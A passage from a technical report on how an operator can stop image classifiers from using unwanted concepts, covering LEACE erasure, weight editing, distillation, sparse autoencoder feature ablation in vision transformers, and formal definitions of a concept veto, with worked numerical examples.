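
New photographs arrive without labels, so the ordinary version of LEACE needs labels only for fitting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its formula:

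$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{1/2}\,\mathbf{P}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{+1/2}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

**μ** is the overall average of the activations and **Σ** is their covariance. Read from right to left, the formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, picks out the part that separates the two groups (**P**), undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula removes at most one direction. Of all edits of this linear kind, it changes the activations least on average. P-ClArC also makes the two groups' averages equal if its direction is the difference between them, but it usually changes the activations more.

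The guarantee covers only linear readouts. If an activation is always 0 without the concept and is −1 or 1 equally often with it, the averages match, but a later layer can recover the concept by ignoring the sign. Erasure in the middle of a network is therefore weaker than erasure just before a linear readout. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can still rank images by whether they contain the concept. Suppose the score is always 0 without the concept, while with it the score is −1 in three quarters of images and 3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, but an image with the concept scores lower than one without it 75% of the time.

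A strong coincidence causes a more serious problem. In the CBDebug example, 90 of the 100 birds are on their matching background. If a network represents each image with two numbers, one for the bird (1 for a waterbird) and one for the background (1 for water), the bird number averages 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land. LEACE then treats this difference of 0.8 as part of the water concept. Afterwards the background number is the same for every image, and the bird number has changed as follows.

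| Group | Images | Bird number before | Bird number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Landbird on land | 45 | 0 | 0.4 |

The averages on water and land are now both 0.5. But the two common groups differ by only 0.2 instead of 1, so the edit has removed most of the useful evidence for telling them apart. The background also still affects the number, but in the opposite direction, with water lowering it by 0.8 for either kind of bird. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the activations and the label, but in this small example it would only stretch the remaining numbers, and the reversed effect of water would remain.

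An operator can avoid this by supplying balanced examples. If each of the four groups had 25 images, the averages would differ only in the background number, and LEACE would not change the bird number. Pairs of the same photograph with and without the artefact help prevent the same problem in ClArC. When Bareeva and colleagues estimated the reflection direction from such pairs, its similarity to the true change in activations rose from 0.47 to 0.62.

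### Rewriting the weights

Another option is to leave the concept in the activations and change how a layer responds to it. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues consider a network that relies on ordinary wheels to recognise cars and so fails on cars with wooden wheels. They modify the network to process any wooden wheel as it would a standard one, which should fix the error for all vehicles at once. If they only fine-tuned it on photographs of cars with wooden wheels, it might still fail on scooters or trucks with wooden wheels.

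The principle is easiest to see in a single linear layer with weights **W**. Let **k** be the layer's input for a wooden wheel and **u** the output it gives for a standard wheel. The smallest change of weights that turns **k** into **u** is

$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} + \frac{(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{W}\mathbf{k})\,\mathbf{k}^{\top}}{\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{k}}$$

Inputs perpendicular to **k** produce the same output as before. If an input overlaps with **k**, as a wooden fence does, its output changes in proportion to the overlap. If the overlap is 30%, the fence's output changes by 30% of the correction meant for the wheel.

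For a veto, the operator would have to supply both the unwanted concept and a neutral concept to replace it. If a bird classifier processed all water as forest, water would no longer count as evidence for a waterbird, but every background would count as evidence for a landbird. P-ClArC has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide which images define the reference point **z**.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) makes a simpler change to CLIP. Its method, SITH, uses singular value decomposition to split weight matrices into components and labels each component with readable concepts. Each component has a strength, called its singular value, and setting that value to zero switches the component off. On Waterbirds, switching off the components related to backgrounds significantly raised both overall and worst-group accuracy. This worked better than TextSpan, an earlier method that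 removes whole attention heads, which are larger units of the network. The operator only has to read the concepts and choose which components to switch off. She needs no example images, but she depends on the concepts describing the components correctly.

### Editing a readable stand-in

Some methods let the operator edit a simpler model, then train the original network to imitate it. *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* (2024) describes a method that shows her a graph for each class, in which the nodes are visual concepts and the edges are the relationships the network has found between them. If she considers part of the graph unreasonable, she can replace a concept or delete an edge. She supplies only this edit and no labelled images.

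A second network, the graph reasoning network, makes predictions from the edited graph. A student network with the same architecture as the original then learns, through knowledge distillation, to reproduce the graph reasoning network's predictions for the classes the user has changed and the original network's predictions for the others.

CBM-HNMU, the method of *Intervening in Black Box* (2025), uses a concept bottleneck model as a stand-in for the original network. Gradients help choose which concepts to change, although a person can also select the relevant part of an image by hand. The method then distills the correction into the original network. The paper acknowledges that some ways of extracting concepts are not tailored to the network, so the concepts may not connect well to the images. An operator could therefore correct a concept that the original network does not use in that form.

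Correcting the stand-in does not guarantee a corrected network, because distillation trains a student network to match the stand-in's answers, and the student can reach those answers in a different way. Suppose the operator removes the concept of water from the stand-in, which then identifies every bird correctly by its beak. On the Waterbirds training set, a student could still match this teacher by relying on the background and memorising the exceptions, much as the first classifier in this report did. The teacher's confidence gives the student some guidance, since it varies with how clearly the beak shows, but the background still correlates with the type of bird as strongly as before.

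Higher accuracy after distillation would therefore not show that the original network had stopped using water. A better check would be to apply Adebayo and colleagues' planted-signal test to the distilled network. Distilling on images with swapped backgrounds would also help, because if the student relied on water, its predictions would then often differ from its teacher's.

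## Can sparse autoencoders give an operator a veto in vision transformers?

To use ClArC or LEACE, an operator needs example images of a concept she already suspects. A sparse autoencoder can give her a list of candidate concepts without such examples, each with a direction she can remove. Most recent work applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers. A vision transformer keeps a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch of an image, and usually one more for the whole image. Every layer reads the tokens and adds its results to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

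### How removing a feature works

The autoencoder learns to rewrite the tokens at one layer as a few active features and then rebuild them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use a common version:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

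Here **x** is a token and **b** is a learned offset. The encoder matrix **W**<sub>enc</sub> gives every feature a score, and the TopK rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of **W**<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt token **x̂** is the offset plus a weighted sum of at most k directions. Training minimises the squared difference between **x** and **x̂**. Because each token can use so few features, the most useful features recur across many images, such as fur or water. Other autoencoders set no limit on the number of active features and instead penalise their total activation.

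To veto feature j, the operator sets z<sub>j</sub> to zero, rebuilds the token and passes it to the next layer. The rebuilt token is never a perfect copy, so someone has to decide what to do with the part of the original that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders whose squared error was below 15% of the token's squared length.

Suppose a token is (2.0, 1.5, 0.4), and the autoencoder rebuilds it as 1.9 units of a beak direction (1, 0, 0) plus 1.4 units of a water direction (0, 1, 0). The error is (0.1, 0.1, 0.4). If the operator removes water and passes on only the rebuilt token, the next layer receives (1.9, 0, 0) and loses the 0.4, whatever it represented. If she adds the error back, the next layer receives (2.0, 0.1, 0.4). This preserves more of the information in the token, but 0.1 units of water remain, and the unexplained 0.4 may also contain information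 about water.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) avoids losing the error by decoding the features before and after an edit and using the difference. For a single feature with direction **d**<sub>j</sub>, this amounts to a subtraction from the original token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Unlike P-ClArC's projection, this subtraction changes nothing when the unwanted feature is inactive in a photograph. That advantage depends on features being selective, and a sparse autoencoder's features are often less sparse than the name suggests. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active features on each image patch.

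### Tracing a shortcut through the layers

Kim and colleagues used ImageNet to train a separate autoencoder for each layer of three transformers: an ordinary classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. They then annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. Early layers mostly had features for colours and lines, and later layers had more for objects. Sixteen non-experts also rated the features and found them easier to interpret than raw activations at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the narrow space between two objects.

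The "residual replacement model" connects these features into a graph, with an extra node in each layer for the autoencoder's error. To explain a prediction, a program estimates how much a feature u affects the class score m through a feature d in the next layer:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

The reference value u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose the score for "freight car" rises by 2 for each unit of a freight-car feature, the freight-car feature rises by 0.5 for each unit of a graffiti feature, and the graffiti feature is 3 units above its median. The importance of the link is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The program picks the most important features in the last layer and works backwards, keeping only the features with the strongest links to those already chosen, which leaves a small circuit that an operator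 can read.

The researchers tested the circuits by measuring how much of the class score remained when they kept only the circuit. On average across circuits of different sizes, 94.1% remained for the ordinary classifier, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with about 30% or less for random circuits.

They then used the circuits to remove shortcuts from the ordinary classifier. For each of seven ImageNet classes with known coincidences, they took one image that showed the coincidence, read a circuit with three features per layer, and chose one feature to remove. In the freight-car circuit, for example, graffiti, container and wheel features fed into the final freight-car feature, and they removed graffiti. The paper's appendix lists the other removed features, including a bird feeder for "hummingbird", eucalyptus for "koala" and a water jet for "fireboat".

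| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

For freight cars, the AUC is the chance that a random picture of a freight car gets a higher freight-car score than a random picture of graffiti with no freight car. Removing the features cut the share of pairs in which the graffiti picture scored higher from 14.6% to 9.6%. SpuFix, an automatic method that analyses all the training images of a class, did only slightly better.

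This is some of the most direct evidence for a veto in a vision transformer, since a person read a short list, chose a feature, and made the network less reliant on it without retraining. But the researchers chose the features themselves and already knew which coincidences to look for. The accuracy figure could also hide damage to a few classes. If 1,000 classes are equally common, a 14-point fall in seven of them lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. And every class can use a feature in the residual stream, so removing "tennis court" to correct "racket" might take away reasonable evidence for "tennis ball".

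### Features that are readable but do little

Changing a feature may have little effect even when an operator fully understands it. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured the interpretability and steerability of all 65,536 features in an autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images.

The interpretability scores come from CLIP-Dissect, a tool that records how active a feature is on each image in a collection, then uses CLIP to score how well each image matches each of 1,197 named concepts. The feature gets the name of the concept whose scores follow its activations most closely, and its interpretability score measures how closely the two match.

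To measure steerability, the researchers set the feature to a high value while the network processed a blank white image. They then asked LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, to say in one word what the picture showed. The steerability score is the similarity in meaning between this answer and the feature's name.

| | Steerability below average | Steerability above average |
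|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| Interpretability below average | 36.3% | 25.0% |

Only about 19% of the features were above average on both interpretability and steerability, though the share rose to 29% when the researchers compared steerability with the average for CLIP's own activations instead. The two properties seem to have little to do with each other, so a clear name is a poor guide to whether a feature can change the output. About 39% of features were above average for interpretability and 44% for steerability. If the scores were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both, which is close to the 19% observed.

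A high steerability score doesn't show that a veto would work, because the test turns a feature up in a blank image, while a veto turns it off in a real one. If a network has five features for water, turning up any one of them might make LLaVA answer "water", but turning one off would leave the other four. The score also depends on which model receives the activations. Across 1,329 concepts, the correlation between steerability in LLaVA and in the image generator UnCLIP was only 0.06, although the two systems used different versions and layers of CLIP.

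The autoencoder had no feature for 27% of the concepts on one ImageNet-related list and 45% of those on another, even though it had trained on ImageNet.

### Adding the operator's own concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy, CB-SAE, combines an autoencoder with a concept bottleneck. They add each feature's two scores, keep the best 30,000 features and delete the rest. The user supplies a list of concepts, and the program trains a new feature for each one that the remaining features don't cover. If **v** is the original activation vector, the new reconstruction is

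$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{D}'\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{D}_{\mathrm{cb}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{c})$$

The first term comes from the retained features. **c** holds the scores for the added concepts, and σ keeps the five highest. Training aims to make the reconstruction match **v**, the concept scores match CLIP's estimate of which concepts appear in the image, and the same concepts recoverable from the reconstruction.

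With LLaVA, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and average steerability from about 0.20 to about 0.26. Nearly all of this gain came from deleting features, since the 30,000 that remained already averaged 0.238 for interpretability and about 0.26 for steerability before anyone added a concept. The added concepts were easier to interpret than those features but slightly less steerable.

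The main benefit is that an operator can ask for a "water background" feature if the autoencoder lacks one. However, the new feature is learned from CLIP's estimates of where water appears, including any errors about boats. The remaining features are unchanged, so they may also carry information about water. Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether their features could steer generated text and images, but not whether removing one makes a classifier stop using a shortcut.

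Deleting the less interpretable features could also work against a veto. On average, these features contributed more to the reconstruction than highly interpretable ones, so they evidently carry information. If one of them represents a hospital artefact with no common name, deleting the feature removes it from the operator's list, but the network can still use the artefact if the autoencoder's error is added back.

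### Removing concepts during training

All these methods edit a network after training, when it may already have little other evidence to rely on. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), described in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), instead removes the unwanted directions while the network is learning a task. A person inspects directions from an autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and marks the ones the model should not use. The program projects these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model runs without the projection.

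In the bird example, a network that cannot access the concept of water during training cannot lower its loss by relying on it, so it has to use something else, such as the beak. This should work even if every waterbird in the training images is on water, whereas CBDebug's reweighting step needs at least a few images of waterbirds on land.

The evidence for CAFT comes from language models. In one test, a model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but the training data always linked gender with profession. In another, it saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to ignore one of them. The test data reversed the coincidental patterns in the training data. In some cases, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%, and features from autoencoders worked better than principal components. CAFT failed on one task that involved two similar grammatical questions, because the researchers found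 it difficult to isolate a feature for either. They also warn that a model could get around the projection if the directions don't fully capture a concept, or could learn a different shortcut that nobody has thought to remove.

Nobody seems to have published a test of CAFT on an image classifier. If a classifier already relies on water before CAFT begins, that reliance could return when the projection is removed. This is because the later layers receive nothing along the water direction while the projection is in place, so training does not directly change how they respond to it. To avoid this, an operator would have to leave the projection in place or start from a network that hasn't yet learned the task.

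Two related methods do use images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) adds a penalty on CLIP's image representations during fine-tuning. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) steers vision transformers away from spurious correlations and reports better accuracy on several harder variants of ImageNet. Neither projects out concepts an operator has forbidden.

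### Comparison with simpler methods

Joseph and colleagues report that suppressing autoencoder features improved CLIP's performance on Waterbirds and CelebA, with the best results in the middle layers. Suppressing features also beat the best earlier defences against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to mislead the network.

Simpler methods can also produce large gains on the same benchmarks. *Whitening*, the rescaling that LEACE applies first, stops a linear readout from giving a cue more weight just because it varies a lot. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without an autoencoder or an operator. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) removed background concepts by splitting up CLIP's representation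 in a different way, and reports a 22.6% improvement in worst-group accuracy. These studies used different set-ups, so their figures don't show which method is best. No published study seems to compare autoencoders with simpler methods on the same network and with the same operator's choices, either on these benchmarks or on medical images.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did compare methods directly, although on an easier task. SALVE uses a feature's direction to edit the readout weights permanently, so the network doesn't need the autoencoder afterwards. If c<sub>j</sub> is the part of the direction that falls on activation j, the edit is

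$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\;1-\alpha\,|c_j|\big)$$

A larger α makes the edit stronger. When Flovik suppressed the main feature for "church", the network almost stopped recognising churches, while other classes changed little. But ROME, a weight-editing method from language models, worked about as well, and so did changing the activations directly. Suppressing a whole class is also easier than removing a coincidental association from it. The formula shrinks every weight attached to an activation that the feature uses, so if water and beaks share an activation, vetoing water weakens both.

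The strongest argument for autoencoders is that they may separate concepts that a single direction would mix. *SteerRM* (2026), which studies language models that score answers, argues that subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text also removes information about quality, while suppressing selected autoencoder features largely preserves it. Autoencoders could well separate water from waterbirds in the same way, but *SteerRM* provides no evidence about images.

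Two further results are reasons for caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained CLIP autoencoders with random ones. Some trained features at two layers showed clearer concepts, but many at two other layers were ambiguous, so trained features were not always clearly different from random ones. An operator could therefore see a pattern in images that a feature has grouped largely by chance. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped its Waterbirds test because the three transformers it used did not seem to learn the spurious correlation. A veto cannot show much benefit on a network that has not learned the correlation it is meant to remove.

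### Features that split, merge or change

An autoencoder may split one concept across several features or merge several concepts into one feature. If it splits water into sea, lake and river, an operator who removes only "lake" leaves the other two in place. In the residual replacement model, the feature that Kim and colleagues removed for "gondola" represented both houses and a river, so an operator could not remove one without the other.

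The features can also change when someone trains the autoencoder again from a different random start. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether a veto would survive this. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer, paired each feature with the one in another autoencoder whose direction was most similar overall, and removed each in turn. If **δ** is the change in the transformer's output from removing the original feature and **δ**′ the change from removing its partner, the error, summed over many images, is

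$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}'-\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

Li counted a veto as carrying over if the error was at most 0.25. A partner that produced the right change at half the strength would barely pass. Across three set-ups with DINOv2 and SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP), 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the matches were meaningful, although many were not interchangeable.

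Features can point in the same direction and still fail the test, because they may be active on different parts of an image. Li's cheaper check compares what two features add at the edited layer:

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here c is the similarity of the two features' directions, r is the ratio of their overall strengths, and ρ is the similarity of their activations across patches. Two water features with identical directions and equal strength (c = r = 1) but an activation similarity of 0.8 have an error of 0.4, which is too high. On the first set of test images, this check was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs when predicting whether a veto would carry over.

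An operator's instruction to "remove feature 2371" therefore applies to only one particular autoencoder. If someone retrains it, the operator has to review the features again or at least run Li's check. Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 images, so training on more images may give more stable features. Li also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of directions can recur across training runs when single features do not. Vetoing a group of related features may therefore be more reliable than vetoing one.

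### How many features would someone have to review?

Lay reviewers in the ProtoPDebug tests took about six seconds to judge each image. At that speed, one reviewer would need about 109 hours to judge each of the 65,536 features in Kulkarni and colleagues' autoencoder once. It would probably take longer, since an abstract feature is harder to judge than a patch that shows either a bird or its background.

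Some features need no review because they are never active. In one autoencoder of the same size, 52,965 features were inactive, which left 12,571 to review, or about 21 hours of work. Keeping only the 30,000 features with the best scores, as CB-SAE does, still leaves 50 hours of work and may discard the feature that matters. Automatic naming makes each feature quicker to read, though the names are unreliable.

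An operator who already suspects a concept can search for its features instead of reading the whole list. *ESSI* (2026) points out that this is harder than naming a feature, and describes several approaches. One trains a series of classifiers to recognise the concept, each using only the strongest features from the one before, until few remain. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) proposes finding and regulating the features tied to gender, race and age. These searches shorten the list a great deal, but, as with TCAV, someone has to think of the concept first.

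Circuits shorten the reading the most. With three features in each of 11 layers, Kim and colleagues had at most 33 features to read for each image, which would take a little over three minutes at the same speed. Reading the circuits for one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 55 hours, so the approach suits an operator worried about a few classes. Each circuit also shows only the coincidences that affect the chosen image. The operator could start with the network's mistakes, such as a painted wall classified as a freight car, because the shortcut is likely to be active there. After each veto, she would need to trace the circuit again, since the network may have a second graffiti feature that was not among the top three before.

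## Can one definition of a veto serve every architecture?

An operator can remove a graffiti feature from a vision transformer, a water prototype from a ProtoPNet, or the word "lake" from a concept bottleneck model. The decision is much the same in each case, but the changes to the networks have little in common, and researchers test them differently. "The network may not use this concept" can mean at least five things, and a network can satisfy one meaning while violating the others.

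### Five meanings of "may not use"

Let C be 1 if an image x contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Y is the image's true class, and Ŷ is the class the network predicts. The network turns x into activations **a** at some layer, and its later layers h turn **a** into the output F(x).

| Meaning | Condition | Methods that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | $w_{cj}=0$ for every class c | FIND, Post-hoc CBM edits, Proto-RSet |
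| Linear erasure | $\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{a},C)=\mathbf{0}$ | LEACE |
| Flat direction | $h(\mathbf{a}+t\mathbf{v})=h(\mathbf{a})$ for every **a** and t | P-ClArC, RR-ClArC |
| Edit invariance | $F(x_{C=1})=F(x_{C=0})$ for every x | Training on images with the concept pasted in, as in CBDebug |
| Independence given the label | $P(\hat Y\mid Y,C)=P(\hat Y\mid Y)$ | Group DRO and CBDebug's reweighting, both indirectly |

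Zero weight means that the readout's weight on concept j is 0. Linear erasure means that no linear probe can recover the concept from the activations, whether or not the output uses that information. A flat direction means that moving the activations any distance t along the concept direction **v** leaves the output unchanged. RR-ClArC only approximates this, because it penalises the slope at the training images.

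Edit invariance compares two versions of the same picture, one with the concept and one without. Independence given the label compares different pictures of the same class and requires the network to make each prediction equally often for pictures with and without the concept. Fairness researchers call this condition equalised odds. In the FIND experiments, the gaps between the sexes in false positives and false negatives measure how far a classifier is from equalised odds.

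CBDebug's reweighting addresses this last condition only indirectly, by removing the training incentive to learn the shortcut. It does not constrain the predictions.

### Passing one test and failing another

After the operator sets the water weight to 0 in the bird model from the first section, the landbird in the harbour still scores 0.3 because of the boats. If someone swaps the harbour for a forest, the score drops to −0.9 and the prediction changes. The model therefore has zero weight on water but lacks edit invariance. A linear probe could still recover the water score, and the model still makes more mistakes on landbirds near water.

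The result depends on the edit. If an image editor drained the harbour and left the boat on dry ground, the score would stay at 0.3. An operator who objects only to water might accept that, but one who objects to all evidence from the setting would not. Edit invariance can also be too strict. A dark bird is harder to see in a forest than on open water, so a network that relies only on the bird may still change its score when the background changes.

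A nonzero weight can even be what makes a network ignore a concept. Suppose reflections raise the beak score by 0.3 whenever there is water in the picture, and the model has learned to compensate:

Score = 1.0 × beak − 0.3 × water − 0.5

Adding water to a photograph raises the first term by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.3, so the score doesn't change. If an operator sees "water" on the list and sets its weight to 0, the output starts to depend on water.

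Linear erasure has a different problem. It requires every linear score to have the same average with and without the concept. In the LEACE example in the section on ordinary networks, 90% of the birds were on their matching background, so a perfect classifier that outputs 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds averages 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land, which violates that requirement. Linear erasure also doesn't guarantee edit invariance, since changing the background in that example still changed the bird number after erasure.

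The flat-direction test depends on how well **v** captures water. If water also moves the activations in some way that **v** doesn't capture, a model can pass the test and its output can still change when someone edits the water in a picture. With the same 90% coincidence, a direction estimated from average activations also contains 0.8 units of beak for every unit of water, so a model that uses only the beak would fail the test even though changing the background never affects its output.

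A network that classifies every image correctly satisfies independence given the label, because its predictions don't vary within a class. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified every training image correctly, so its predictions on those images were independent of the background within each class. On new images, however, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

A network can also ignore water and still fail this test. A test set might contain 50 waterbirds on water, 40 of them gulls and 10 geese, and 50 on land, 10 of them gulls and 40 geese. A network that ignores the background, recognises every gull and misses half the geese would correctly classify 90% of the birds on water and 60% of those on land.

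Variations on these examples separate the remaining pairs, so in general none of the five conditions implies another. Some do coincide under extra assumptions:

- In a linear readout, if **v** is the axis of a single concept score, a flat direction is the same thing as zero weight.
- If every edit of the concept moves the activations only along **v**, a flat direction guarantees edit invariance.
- If the concept's presence is unrelated to everything else in the pictures of a class, edit invariance guarantees independence given the label.

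The Waterbirds dataset roughly satisfies the last assumption, since Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds. A gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land is therefore reasonable evidence that the background affects the output. In ordinary photographs, the same gap might come from the geese rather than the background.

The right condition also depends on the reason for the veto. If the concept is only coincidentally correlated with the label, as water is, edit invariance is close to what the operator wants. For gender in the surgeon-and-nurse task, she may care more about equal error rates. Neither is enough for the pneumonia model. If it predicted the patients' recorded outcomes perfectly, its predictions would be independent of asthma given the label, but it would still rank asthmatic patients as safe, because their outcomes reflect the better care they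 received.

### What the operator points at

The first three conditions also require someone to specify where the concept is in the network. They would do this with a word in a bottleneck model, a prototype in a ProtoPNet, a direction in an ordinary network, or a numbered feature in a sparse autoencoder. Each of these identifies the concept in only one trained network.

The simplest place to find a concept would be a single unit. Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks probably don't store human concepts in single units. In his account, a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present and removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A veto needs both conditions, because the operator finds the concept by its activity, and deleting the part only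 matters if it affects the prediction.

Much of the evidence for single-unit concepts comes from network dissection, a method that compares the region where a unit is active with the region where people see a concept. It divides the overlap by the combined area and counts 4% or more as a match. Freiesleben points out that even the best examples reached only about 30%, and that up to 37 units in one ResNet matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units lowered performance on the affected classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one case. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do only minor damage, but he cites no test of this.

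His argument is compatible with concepts spread over many units, the kind that concept directions and autoencoders are used to find. But it rules out defining a universal veto as switching off "the water neuron".

### Two general schemes

Bontempelli and colleagues proposed a common framework in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Gray-box Models* (2021), an earlier version of the paper that separates errors in concepts from errors in how a model combines them. A gray-box model, in their sense, computes concept activations φ<sub>j</sub>(x) and then aggregates them. In the simplest case, the score for class c is

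$$s_c(x)=\sum_j w_{cj}\,\varphi_j(x)$$

This covers both prototype networks and word-based bottlenecks. The paper proposes a procedure for finding bugs in the concepts and in the aggregation, and deciding which to fix first.

Bontempelli and colleagues also explain why a veto shouldn't refer to a concept by its number. Suppose concept 3 responds to a yellow square that accompanies one class by coincidence, and the operator forbids concept 3. If training continues, concept 3 may come to represent something harmless while concept 7 learns the yellow square. The ban would then block the harmless concept and miss the yellow square. Their 2021 paper, which has no experiments, proposes penalising any concept that resembles the forbidden one, whatever its number, either for one class or for all. ProtoPDebug later put this into practice with image cut-outs.

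The scheme does not apply to an ordinary classifier, which has no concept layer. It also cannot describe a veto in the hybrid Post-hoc CBM, where a second readout uses the activations directly.

Enouen and Galhotra's definition is slightly broader. Their model is a pair {φ, h}, in which the encoder φ turns an image into m concept scores and the readout h turns the scores into a class. The readout is typically a sparse linear layer, but it doesn't have to be. The model can find its concepts by any method, as long as each concept has an explanation that a person can understand. That requirement is the definition's main restriction, because almost any classifier is an encoder followed by a readout. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the framework could extend to ordinary networks whose neurons someone has interpreted.

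In this framework, the operator removes concepts for the whole task, which excludes vetoes for a single class. The retrained model should still perform well by relying on other concepts, but the definition doesn't specify how to check whether the forbidden ones still affect its predictions. The experiments use worst-group accuracy, which is reasonable when the operator objects to the same spurious correlation that the benchmark measures. It would be little help in checking a veto on a concept that predicts well in every group.

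### Concepts that count by their absence

Both schemes have the operator look for concepts that are present in pictures. A network can also use the fact that something is missing. The following two models give every photograph the same score if "dry" equals 1 − water:

Score = 1.0 × beak + 2.0 × water − 0.9

Score = 1.0 × beak − 2.0 × dry + 1.1

An operator looking for water will find it in the first model. In the second, the pictures that most activate "dry" might show forests, streets and living rooms, and she may not realise that they all lack water.

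Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues call this an encoded absence in *What is Missing?* (2026). A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. Edit invariance uses the same comparison, but for the whole network.

To see how common this is, they took networks trained on ImageNet and found the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier. They then pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where activation fell from −0.14 without a patch to −0.18 with a random patch and −0.24 with the chosen one. In their examples, a channel that responds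 to one breed of dog is often suppressed by features of a similar breed, which helps to tell the two apart.

Their second experiment comes closer to a veto. They added a colourful patch to every benign skin lesion in the training set and to none of the malignant ones. One correction penalised the patch's influence on the "benign" score, much as Ross and colleagues penalise marked pixels. A second penalised its influence on the "malignant" score as well. The table gives average accuracy over the two diagnoses.

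| Correction | Patch on benign lesions, as in training | Patch on malignant lesions | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

After the presence-only correction, a patch no longer counted as strong evidence for "benign", but the lack of one still counted as evidence for "malignant". The network correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and 17% of those with one.

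Hesse and colleagues conclude that covering the absence of patches as well removes the bias, because the network then reaches 81% accuracy, the same as one trained without patches. However, this comparison uses photographs with no patches in them. Adding a patch to photographs of malignant lesions still lowered accuracy from 88% to 43%, so the network is far from edit invariance. The additional penalty also roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

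An operator with a linear readout can catch some of these cases by vetoing a concept for every class, including classes where its weight is negative. If an earlier layer has turned "water" into "dry", she has to add water to some images and remove it from others.

### When the list has a gap

A veto on listed concepts also depends on the list being complete enough. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect some missing concepts from contradictions among the known ones. They give the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by his distances to the North and South Poles. He expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. If he dives into the ocean, both shrink, which he can't explain without a concept of depth.

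To look for such contradictions in a network, they train three models on the same activations: an ordinary classifier, a bottleneck model with the known concepts, and a sparse autoencoder. This gives a direction **q** for every known concept and a direction **d** for every autoencoder feature. They compare directions by their effect on the task:

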